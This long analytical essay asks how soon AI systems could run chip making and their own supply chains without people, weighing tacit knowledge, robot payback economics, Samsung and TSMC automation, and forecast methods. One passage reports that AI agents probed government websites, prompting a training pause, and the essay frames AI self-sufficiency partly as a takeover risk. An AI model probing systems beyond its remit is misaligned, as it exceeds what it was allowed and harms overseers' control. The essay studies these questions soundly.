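MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the idea to a much larger industry. They argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them rather than just copy the old designs. Lee makes a similar argument about chips.

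Physicists badly underestimated the practical work of building the first atomic bomb. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

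But Los Alamos also shows how quickly people can acquire such knowledge. The laboratory opened in 1943, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, and tested one in July 1945. It had no experienced designers to learn from, but it had plenty of talent and money. The chip industry took nearly eighty years to get from the first transistor to today's chips, which makes Lee's "decades" sound reasonable, but much of that time went into inventing machines that still exist in his thought experiment.

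### Skills that nobody can explain

The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some jobs but not others. Programmers used to have to write down every rule a computer followed. Computers therefore replaced many clerks and bookkeepers, whose work follows known rules, but not cleaners, who recognise objects and move around them without being able to say how, or managers, who rely on judgement.

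Machine learning has weakened this argument. Nobody gave language models the rules of English grammar, and the robots that fold shirts learned from recordings rather than instructions. Autor himself had pointed to machine learning as a possible way around the problem. The fact that nobody can explain a skill is therefore no longer a strong reason to think machines can't learn it. But machines need examples to learn from, or a way to practise and find out whether they have succeeded.

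The simplest way to get relational knowledge is to ask the people who have it. An AI system could ask a thousand technicians the same question, compare their answers with the maintenance records and notice what most of them had forgotten to mention. Like the laser builders, it would still have trouble with facts it didn't know to ask about. Working beside the technicians should reveal many of those facts, but both methods are possible only while the technicians are alive.

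Somatic knowledge depends on the limits of the human body. Collins mentions cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly and the rider might have time to follow written instructions for balancing. A computer can react fast enough to follow such rules on Earth. A machine may also do without the skill, for example by measuring the pressure on a seal instead of feeling it. Skills are difficult to automate when no sensor measures what the fingertips feel, because the machine then has no data to learn from.

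Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest for machines to acquire, but much of it would stop mattering if there were no people. He argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how much variation in the bread is acceptable, because that depends on the people who eat it. An AI population making chips for its own use would only need to know whether the chips worked. Engineers share habits that are hard to write down, such as knowing when to distrust a strange reading, but a newcomer could learn those from what happened to the wafers afterwards.

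Collective knowledge is different from knowledge that is merely spread among many people. No single person knows how to run a chip factory, but if each of the thousands who work there could explain or demonstrate their own part, their combined knowledge would still be relational and somatic. If so, Collins's view implies that most of the chip industry's knowledge can be made explicit. That favours Cotra's position on whether AI can learn it, though it doesn't show how long the learning would take.

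### Learning from the workers

Cotra gives Lee two replies. One is that AI companies will already have trained their systems on the Taiwanese workers' tacit knowledge, because automating their jobs is profitable. The companies would do this with reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, and the AI would still have the knowledge after the workers disappeared.

This requires access to the factories. TSMC's know-how is a large part of its advantage over its competitors, and some of its customers now develop both AI systems and their own chips. TSMC would have good reason to be as careful with them as the physicists were with one another. It could train AI systems for its own use and keep what they learned to itself, and each of its suppliers could do the same. If every human then died, the knowledge would be split among separate AI systems, which would have to start sharing it. Lee allows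 for a similar possibility, that "there's some AI out there that has all the information the other AIs need".

Some companies already record people at work with wearable sensors. According to the Hindustan Times, the San Francisco start-up Asimov sometimes offers to cover the whole salary of an employee who wears them, if the job is interesting enough. It also runs a cleaning business whose cleaners wear sensors. A customer's first three-hour clean is free, and later visits cost from $10 an hour. The newspaper infers from this that data from a new home is worth more to Asimov than data from a home it has already recorded.

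Rare problems are even harder to record than unfamiliar kitchens. If a technician meets a certain fault once in ten years, a year's recording of one technician has about a 10% chance of capturing it. Recording 1,000 technicians for a year should capture it about 100 times. TSMC, with roughly 84,000 employees, is large enough to collect examples of faults that any one person hardly ever sees. A small supplier with five technicians would have to wait two years on average for one example. Recordings also wouldn't always show why a technician did something, so technicians would need to answer questions from the AI systems.

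For this reason, Cotra's reply is stronger for chip factories than for obscure suppliers. Clara Collier pointed out in the debate that the many companies further up the supply chain offer less incentive for this kind of specialised training. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn most of these companies' tasks together. That may well be true of the physical movements, but a robot could learn that one pump in a chemical plant behaves oddly only if someone told it or it had worked there.

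### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's factories in Arizona are a real case of passing this knowledge to new people. Cheng (2026), in *Rebuilding the American edge*, describes the project as an example of how complicated it is to restore technical expertise a country lost long ago. TSMC announced the site in 2020. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local ones.

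The first factory eventually began mass production in the last quarter of 2024. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that the site made a profit of NT$16.14 billion, or about $514 million, in 2025, its first full year. TSMC told a Taiwanese minister that it was surprised by how smoothly the trial run went. TradingCenter's Italian report *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* says that by December 2026 the chip designer AMD had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona, and that Apple expected more than 100 million chips from there in 2026. These results would be very unlikely if the factory had to throw away most of its chips.

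TSMC's second Arizona factory may start faster than its first. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, says that TSMC planned to begin moving equipment into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and aims to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. If it meets that schedule, it will have gone from the first machines to volume production in a year or less, on a more advanced process than the first factory's.

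Lee suspected that the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge to America might be the main obstacle to building more chip factories. That difficulty seems to have caused some delay and expense in Arizona, but TSMC still succeeded there within a few years. However, TSMC transferred the knowledge by moving people, as the laser builders did, and Focus Taiwan reports that the company still has trouble getting visas for workers from abroad. TSMC's experience therefore supports Cotra's claim that newcomers can learn the work while the experts are available, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the experts were gone.

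### Learning by trial and error

Cotra's other reply is that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could recover the missing knowledge themselves from textbooks and experiments, so an unfamiliar task "doesn't spell doom". This doesn't require recordings of the workers, but the AI systems would need enough time and materials to allow for failed attempts.

A failed attempt at a TEA laser cost a few weeks and some metal. Chips are much less forgiving because so many steps have to go right. Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that any failure ruins the chip. The share of good chips is then

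*p*^1000

| Chance that each step succeeds | Share of good chips |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

An AI system that had learned to do every step correctly 99% of the time would produce one working chip in about 23,000. Real factories measure wafers between steps, so they can find a bad step without waiting for the finished chip, and they can try many settings at once on different wafers. But some faults show up only in the final test. If a wafer spent three months in the factory, twenty corrections for such faults, each depending on the result of the one before, would take five years.

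Mistakes can also be expensive even with experienced staff. MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on market sources, says that a power cut at a gas supplier stopped TSMC's Arizona factory for several hours in the third quarter of 2025. The factory had to scrap several thousand wafers, and its profit for the quarter fell by 99%. AI systems that were still learning would have many such accidents, some of which might damage machines the systems didn't yet know how to replace.

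On the other hand, AI systems could share what they learned much better than the laser builders did. The British university groups hardly cooperated, partly because they saw one another as competitors, and some struggled with problems that others had already solved. If one robot found where the capacitor had to go, every robot running the same software could receive that information within the hour. AI systems could also use cruder chips at first, since older designs take fewer steps to make and tolerate more errors.

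### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI could help people with no teacher do work that normally takes hands-on training. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone and received no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

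The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people less likely to succeed. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

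Other results were somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had more completions on all but one. They then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success, had no effect or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the comparison they had planned.

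Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn things like sterile technique better from watching than from reading. The laser builders found the same when they visited one another. Cell culture was also much easier than expected. Scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people who had neither a mentor nor AI managed it. Evidently, some knowledge that experts pass on in person can be learned from public videos, though there are probably few videos on repairing a lithography machine.

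The AI models often failed at things that people can write down. In the DNA task, they frequently gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models are likely to make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the trial may understate how much they would help, though it can't show by how much. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025, used through a chat window by beginners who often couldn't tell good advice from bad. Two fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a picture. A newer model that watched through a camera and interrupted when someone was about to make a mistake would be much closer to the AI-directed labour that Cotra has in mind.

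The trial is even less informative about robots. Its participants had human hands, so a robot might do worse with the same advice. But an average success rate is a poor guide to what a group of machines could do if they can copy one another. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, and their success didn't help the other 73. If they had been identical robots running the same software, all 77 could have had the skill the next day.

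### How long the AI systems could take

The AI systems might survive even a restart that took decades. If 10% of their remaining chips failed each year and they could make no new ones, they would still have 59% after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. They could make the chips last longer by keeping some switched off as spares, and more efficient software would let them do more with the rest. Power stations and cooling systems would probably be a more urgent problem, because they need repairs within days or weeks. The tacit knowledge of electricians and pump mechanics may therefore matter more for survival than that of chip engineers, although it is far more common and better documented.

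How long a restart would take depends mostly on how much of the work the AI systems had already been doing. If they had only designed chips and written software, Lee's guess of decades seems fair, since they would have to discover thousands of undocumented details in many industries at once. If they had run the factories for several years and called a technician only for unusual faults, they would already know most of those details, and a few months or years would be more likely. Any forecast that puts self-sufficient AI soon after capable robots arrive should therefore allow some years for the machines to work alongside people.

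A chip maker that used AI to run its equipment could measure how much the AI still depended on people's tacit knowledge. It could count how often the AI had to ask a person for help, and how often the answer was not in any document or recording. If the second count fell steadily towards zero at TSMC but hardly changed at its suppliers, Lee's worry would apply mainly to the suppliers.

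## Judging whether anyone has reason to automate the last human tasks

Even if AI systems could learn everything a chip factory's technicians know, the owner would replace the technicians only if that was profitable. Replacing the last few is a separate decision from replacing most of them. A factory that has cut its staff from 1,000 to 10 has already saved about 99% of the wages. Replacing the last ten would save only about 1% more, and those ten are probably doing the jobs that machines do worst. AI would still need humans until someone replaced those ten too, or at least had robots ready to take over.

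### The demand for chips

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Clara Collier suggested that automating a TSMC factory would be far more profitable than automating lunch deliveries. Lee wasn't sure. TSMC would save thousands of salaries, but he asked whether the factories would run dramatically faster without people and, if not, why automation would be hugely profitable.

Cotra answered that the gain would come mostly from having more factories. AI companies are already straining TSMC, and she thinks it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips in a year or two. If machines could do the scarce work, companies could increase production and move some of it to the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but doubted that routine labour limits their number. He suspected that Taiwanese expertise might matter more.

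Cotra also expects regulation and habit to cause no more than a couple of years' delay inside the AI industry, because it isn't a heavily regulated consumer business and its culture favours new technology. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that stage of production itself. She expects companies to have automated much of the stack with earlier AI systems by the time the last necessary abilities arrive, so that swapping in newer systems will be quick.

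The AI industry has the money for vertical integration. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025, much of it for data centres. Samsung, which makes memory chips for data centres, increased its first-quarter operating profit by roughly 750% from a year earlier, according to AFP's *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026). But vertical integration is easier in some places than others. Google designs its own AI chips but still depends on TSMC to make them. An AI company could easily afford to buy the maker of an obscure valve, but it would first have to notice that the valve was holding it back.

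### How soon a robot pays for itself

A firm has reason to automate a task when the full cost of the machine, including repairs and supervision, falls below the wages it replaces. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in about six weeks.

Real robots are slower and need more help. If a robot costs *P*, works *h* hours a week at a fraction *s* of human speed, replaces labour at *w* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars a week to run, the number of weeks until it has paid for itself is

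*P* / (*s* × *h* × *w* − *c*)

| $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour | Saving per week | Weeks to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 168 hours a week, no running costs | $5,040 | 6 |
| 40% of human speed, 100 hours a week, no running costs | $1,200 | 25 |
| The same, with $200 of repairs a week | $1,000 | 30 |
| The same, with repairs and one supervisor for every five robots | $400 | 75 |
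| The same, with repairs and one supervisor for every three robots | Nothing | Never |

At 40% of human speed, about the pace of the bearing-loading robots at ZhaoFeng, 100 hours of robot work a week replace one full-time job. Even a 75-week payback would attract many firms. Supervision matters more than the purchase price, because a robot that needs a third of someone's attention is a bad investment at any price.

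These figures assume that the robot always has work to do, but the last human tasks at a site may take very little time. If a job takes a person two hours a week, replacing that person saves $60 a week. A $30,000 robot would then need 500 weeks, or almost ten years, to pay for itself, and it would probably wear out before that.

The calculation changes if someone has to be on hand in case something goes wrong. Keeping a $30-an-hour worker at a remote mine day and night costs $5,040 a week, even if that worker is busy for only two hours. A robot that can wait there in the worker's place pays for itself in six weeks. So Lee's example of a mine in Chile that always needs a person nearby is also an example of a job well worth automating. But the robot has to handle every emergency, because if it can handle only nine out of ten, the mine still needs the person and saves almost nothing.

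### Specialised machines and humanoids

Lee points out that a factory seldom has to choose between a humanoid and a person, because a simpler robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of the job. That robot is cheaper, lasts longer and is easier to repair than a humanoid, and the factory needs a person only to set the box of parts beside it. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and then expand the whole system.

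Suppose a fixed arm does 90% of a job that used to cost $1,200 a week in wages, and a person spends four hours a week bringing it parts. A humanoid that took over only the carrying would save $120 a week and pay for itself in 250 weeks. If it could serve ten such arms, it would save $1,200 a week and pay for itself in 25 weeks. A humanoid is worth buying for these leftover tasks only if it can do many different ones, including clearing jams.

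Firms could also redesign the work so that nobody has to carry anything. Binder argues that production needs dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a power tool and pull its trigger if the tool is mounted on its arm. He notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Specialised machines could therefore go further than Lee expects. But someone has to pay for each redesign, and one that removes only four hours of work a week has the same weak return as a humanoid that removes those four hours.

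A firm's choice between fixed robot arms and humanoids matters a great deal for AI self-sufficiency, even if the two cost the same. If the only person in a factory of fixed arms carries parts to them and then dies, the arms stop when the parts run out. In a factory of humanoids, one of the robots might be able to take over the carrying, slowly at first. Cotra's test is whether the machines could manage without people, so AI would not necessarily depend on a worker whom a firm kept for being cheaper. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine" for a related reason. If robotics progressed quickly while factories made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

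### Why firms may stop at 99%

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for Lee's view that firms will stop short of full automation. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be and leaves the remaining work to people. Near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy, which is often cheap. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to establish how accurately each task must be done. At the level of single firms, the work worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run as well as on the way to full automation.

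A much simpler model shows the logic. Suppose a task costs *W* a year in wages, and AI good enough to leave only a share *r* of the work to people costs *k*/*r* a year. The total cost is

*Wr* + *k*/*r*

which is lowest when *r* = √(*k*/*W*). If *W* is $1 million and *k* is $100, the firm should leave 1% of the work to people and spend $10,000 on wages and $10,000 on AI. Cutting the human share to 0.1% would save $9,000 in wages but add $90,000 to the cost of the AI.

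Suppose a hundred such firms share the same AI. Together they should leave only 0.1% of their work to people. Li and colleagues also find that automation becomes worthwhile for far more tasks when one AI service can serve the whole economy, though firms that adopt it typically still leave a small share to people. In the simple model, the hundred firms together would employ ten times as many people as the first firm did alone, because there is a hundred times as much work and the human share is only ten times smaller.

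The simple model rules out full automation by assumption, since the cost becomes infinite as *r* approaches zero. In practice, nobody needs to check a machine that makes no more mistakes than a person, and Li and colleagues allow for full automation once AI is accurate enough for the task. Their 11% also reflects current prices and only one kind of AI. A general model that already understood a task would need much less extra training.

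High stakes can also be a reason to keep a few people. Suppose a factory makes $10 billion worth of chips a year and its last hundred workers cost $10 million a year. A lost day of production would cost about $27 million, so if replacing the workers led to one extra lost day every two years, the factory would lose more than it saved. Economists call this O-ring production, meaning that one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. The name comes from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The remaining workers may even get harder to replace, since each can give more time and care to the few tasks that are left.

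The cost of handing work between people and machines can also make a lone human task worth automating. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps and includes this cost. Suppose a person can do a step for $2, a machine can do it for $3, and each hand-off costs $1. If machines do the steps before and after, using the person costs $4 because the work is handed over twice, so the machine is cheaper overall. Firms therefore tend to automate several neighbouring steps at once. This supports Cotra's view for jobs in the middle of an automated production line, but less so for repairs, which happen outside the normal sequence.

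### When people become scarce

A 1% share of the cost need not stay at 1%. Two kinds of task are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with wafers and the technicians who keep the wafer-printing machines running. Economists often describe output in such cases with a formula of this kind:

*Y* = 1 / (0.99/*M* + 0.01/*H*)

*M* is the amount of machine work and *H* the amount of human work, both compared with today. Human work starts at 1% of the cost. The table shows what happens if machine work grows while human work stays the same.

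| Machine work | Output | Share of income that goes to the workers | Their pay, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9% | 84 times |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 2,500 times |

The firm's output can never exceed 100 times its starting level, however many machines it adds, because the number of workers limits it. No employer would pay 2,500 times the old wage, but the calculation shows how strong the motive to replace those workers would become. That motive would arise only once workers were hard to find. If the firm can hire a hundred times as many of them, output grows a hundredfold, their pay stays the same and their share of the cost remains 1%.

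Because the last human tasks make up a small share of costs, there is less incentive to automate them while workers are plentiful, but the incentive will grow when workers become scarce. For unskilled tasks, that may take a long time, because AI will have put many people who could do them out of work. Skilled repair workers could become scarce much sooner, and the incentive to automate their work is probably already strong.

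*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that automation would then keep spreading. In its model, machines improve at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are complements, investment goes to those where machines have little data, because these hold back the rest. Wages still rise for the work people do, an example of the Baumol effect, in which work that does not get more productive becomes more expensive. But the spread of automation outweighs this, and the economy approaches full automation. Surprisingly, automation can stall if tasks substitute for one another too easily, since firms could then concentrate on the few things machines already do well. The result depends on machines being able to learn any task given enough data, which Lee disputes.

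*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reports that, by economists' estimates, people and machines are far from interchangeable in today's economy. But those estimates are based on machines that could not do the work people still do, so they can't show how quickly firms would replace people once robots could do that work.

The slow gains from AI in software are consistent with unautomated tasks holding back the rest. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that, with AI, coding activity rose by as much as 180% but software releases rose by only 30%. Other steps, such as testing and deciding what to build, evidently limited how fast software could be released. The result can be read as evidence that partial automation achieves little, or as a reason for software companies to automate those other steps next.

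### Bonuses and strikes in South Korea

South Korea's memory-chip boom shows how much workers can gain when demand for their product soars. The Straits Times' *Samsung chip employees to get $432,000 average bonus under strike deal* (2026) reports that, after a strike threat in May 2026, Samsung agreed to share up to 12% of its chip division's operating profit with about 78,000 employees. The bonuses would average 509 million won each, or well over US$300,000 (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). At its rival SK hynix, bonuses are roughly 700 million won for each of about 35,000 staff, according to Nam's *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (2026).

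These sums don't closely follow how hard people are to replace. The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash* (2026) reports union estimates of about 600 million won for memory workers, whose business has more profit to share, and 200 to 300 million for workers in the foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Yet the foundry lines depend more on people. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) says that a strike in the spring cut foundry output by more than half, compared with 18% on the highly automated memory lines.

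The 18% fall is also a rough measure of how much a modern factory depends on its workers from hour to hour. The loss would almost certainly be larger if everyone disappeared, because some staff presumably stayed at work and a short strike ends before much equipment breaks.

Under the Samsung deal, the bonus pool is a share of profit, so employing fewer people would leave it the same size and give each remaining worker more. If Samsung automated 99% of the jobs and kept the rule, the last 780 workers would receive more than $30 million each. The deal runs for ten years, and Samsung would surely try to change it long before then. But a small group of workers who can stop production can demand a lot, which gives a company reason to replace them even when their ordinary wages are trivial.

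Low-paid workers outside the factory can cause the same trouble. Chen (2026) reports in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a strike by concrete-mixer drivers disrupted major chip-factory construction sites in June 2026. Samsung's quickest remedy would be for its builders to pay the drivers more. A truck maker has a better reason than Samsung to develop a driverless mixer, because it could sell the truck to every builder in the country. No such market exists for automating an obscure task that only a few sites need.

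### Samsung's plans for 2030

According to press reports, Samsung plans to have chip factories without any staff by 2030. Clubic says that the company has talked of such factories since 2023, and that TSMC, SK hynix and Intel are also aiming for autonomous factories by about 2030. But when Samsung (2026) announced in February that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, it did not promise to remove everyone. It said it would use humanoids and specialised robots to operate production lines, move materials and assemble products. It also said the plan would improve workplace safety, which suggests that some people would still work there.

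Samsung has made the most progress in packaging, the stage at which finished chips get their protective casing and connections. On the lines it has converted to run without operators, production staff fell by about 85%, equipment breakdowns fell by almost 90% and overall efficiency more than doubled, according to Clubic. Fewer breakdowns mean fewer repairs, so a factory can get rid of some human tasks without building a robot to do them. Samsung has also begun to share fault data with more than sixty equipment suppliers, who can now diagnose problems remotely. But the performance figures are Samsung's own and cover only a fraction of its packaging lines, and the cut in staff is smaller than the 95 to 99% that Lee expects.

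Samsung is now trying to automate the manual work that remains in its factories. ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) says that the company's chip division has set up a robotics team to minimise such work, which includes maintaining equipment, supplying parts and looking after buildings. The division plans to choose outside partners in 2026, test their technology in 2027 and put robots into its factories from 2028. Elsewhere in the company, engineers have built a humanoid for precise factory work, with a motor for each finger joint. Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, reports that they showed it to the board in November and that Samsung will use its humanoids in its own plants first.

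This is good evidence against the idea that nobody will bother to automate the last tasks. Samsung, a leading chip maker, has assigned a team to replace maintenance workers, and the company can spread the cost over many factories. The dates are less convincing. If the first robots arrive in 2028, Samsung will have about two years to make them reliable enough to work on some of the most expensive machines in the world. A few packaging lines may well run almost without people by 2030, but an entire chip factory that never needs a technician seems unlikely by then.

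### Regulation and pauses

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but doubts it could stop it. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build the factories in a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to give it up, every other country would be enormously tempted to use it. He adds that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

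His argument is strongest against a ban on all automation. A rule requiring every power station to keep a few licensed operators would cost the owners very little, so they would have little reason to move or to campaign against it. But it would keep AI dependent on people only if the operators did something that no machine on the site could do. If they merely watched, the station would keep running without them.

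Governments can also act quickly. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The more likely obstacle to self-sufficiency is a long series of such measures on models, chips and robots, each delaying it by months.

AI companies slowed down at times in 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. The same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Trump, however, vowed never to "stifle" AI. By November a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, led a robot benchmark, so the pause evidently did not delay the company for years.

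These pauses affected the training and use of AI models, but chip factory construction continued. A pause of a few months would hardly change a ten-year forecast, and firms could use the time to install the AI and robots they already had. An agreement lasting several years would change the forecasts much more, especially Cotra's, which relies on large increases in general intelligence. Lee's would change less because it depends mostly on robot bodies.

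### Self-sufficiency as a by-product

No firm sells self-sufficient AI. TSMC's customers want chips, and none will pay extra for a factory that could keep running if no humans were left. Self-sufficiency would have to emerge from thousands of firms each automating their last human tasks, or buying versatile robots, for their own reasons.

That makes gaps likely. Suppose AI depends on 100 processes that have no substitute, and each has a 99% chance of working without people by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 will work without people by then is only about 37%. The true figure would be higher, because a robot good enough to replace the last worker in one plant could probably replace the last worker in many others. With specialised machines alone, someone would have to invest separately in closing each gap, so Cotra's confidence in general-purpose robots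 matters as much here as it does for skill.

Someone might still pursue self-sufficiency on purpose. Binder argues that an automated economy would need no defence workers to build its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with few people could become a great military power. A government that wanted its arms industry to keep running through a war or a plague would have a reason to pay to automate the last tasks, and it could accept waiting ten years to recover the money or never recovering it. But it would also need to control the mines, the chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment, and no country controls all of those today.

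## Combining the judgements into a date

One way to combine separate judgements about robots, tacit knowledge and incentives into a date is to list everything that has to happen, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They estimated a 0.4% chance that it would arrive by 2043.

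| Step | Chance by 2043, if the steps above it happen |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
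| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

Seven of the ten probabilities are above 50%, but multiplying all ten gives a chance of success close to zero. The lowest, 16%, depends on an estimate that a computer needs about a million operations to match one firing of a synapse, the connection between two brain cells. Critics thought this estimate was far too high. Sanders replied that an estimate ten to a hundred times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to that step's probability. Even an increase from 16% to 36% would raise the final answer to only 0.9%. To get a much higher answer, a critic has to dispute many of the probabilities or how the steps are combined.

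### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. For two steps,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*)

One critic objected that the steps were correlated. For example, if AGI becomes cheap to run, people will probably also build a lot of chips. Sanders agreed, but said that he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power was already conditional on success in the earlier steps, and they would have given a much lower number otherwise.

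It is hard to imagine such a world well enough to give it the right probabilities. Another critic thought the essay's estimate of the chance of a depression, 0.5% a year or about 10% over twenty years, was much too high for an economy in which AI already did a fifth of today's work. Sanders answered that nobody can count on AGI's help in building the computers needed to create the first AGI. That reply is fair for chips but weaker for the late stages of self-sufficiency, such as mass-producing robots and automating the last human jobs, because very capable AI could help with those.

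Christiano, who now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, raised the more basic objection that many of the steps were not separate requirements, because doing very well at one could make up for doing badly at another. Suppose success depends on the total of five independent scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the total is above average half the time.

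Christiano gave robots as one example. He said very powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. AI in between might manage with robots that cost millions of dollars each. Sanders doubted that existing bodies could do most human jobs even with human-level AGI controlling them, since hardly anyone pays people to operate robots remotely. Christiano replied that by "powerful" he had meant AI beyond human level.

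This disagreement can change the answer a great deal. Suppose extremely capable AI and excellent robot bodies each have a 50% chance, and the two are independent. Automation then has a 25% chance if it needs both and a 75% chance if either is enough. The chance for self-sufficient AI is probably in between, because better software has made existing robot arms far more useful without giving them a sense of touch.

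The list also has no steps for events that could speed up AGI, and it would be fairer if it did. It treats a war over Taiwan only as a possible delay, though one critic saw about a 20% chance that such a war would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who adds enough steps can make almost anything look impossible, including things that have already happened. One commenter defended the method, noting that businesses use it quite successfully to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. But a business can check each step against thousands of past customers, while forecasters have no past case of a civilisation automating itself to check against.

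Self-sufficient AI within ten years might require five steps: robots become skilled enough, reliable enough and numerous enough, AI systems acquire the tacit knowledge, and firms automate the last human tasks. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance and multiplies gets 33%. To reach 50%, the steps would need to average 87%.

A common cause can raise the chance that all five steps succeed without changing the 80% chance of each. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI learns to pick up any job quickly, and that each step has a 95% chance if it does and a 70% chance if it doesn't. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all five succeed is now 41%. If there is also a 10% chance that AI succeeds without robots when the robot route fails, perhaps through Cotra's tiny biological machines, the total rises to 47%. All these inputs are invented, but they show that someone could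 come close to Cotra's forecast without being nearly certain of every step.

### One after another or all at once

Dates raise a similar problem. Suppose, for illustration, that capable control software takes 5 years, adequate robot bodies 5, mass production 6 and automating the remaining human tasks 4. The total time depends on which steps can overlap.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|
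| Each step waits for the one before | 5 + 5 + 6 + 4 | 20 |
| Software and bodies together, then production, then residual tasks | 5 + 6 + 4 | 15 |
| Software, bodies and production together, then residual tasks | 6 + 4 | 10 |
| The same, but half of production has to wait for the finished body | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12 |

The same guesses about how hard each step is can therefore produce a date either ten or twenty years away. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said her ten-year forecast came from expecting "parallel automation of the physical stack and the software stack", along with big increases in AI's general intelligence. She pointed out that people are already trying to do both.

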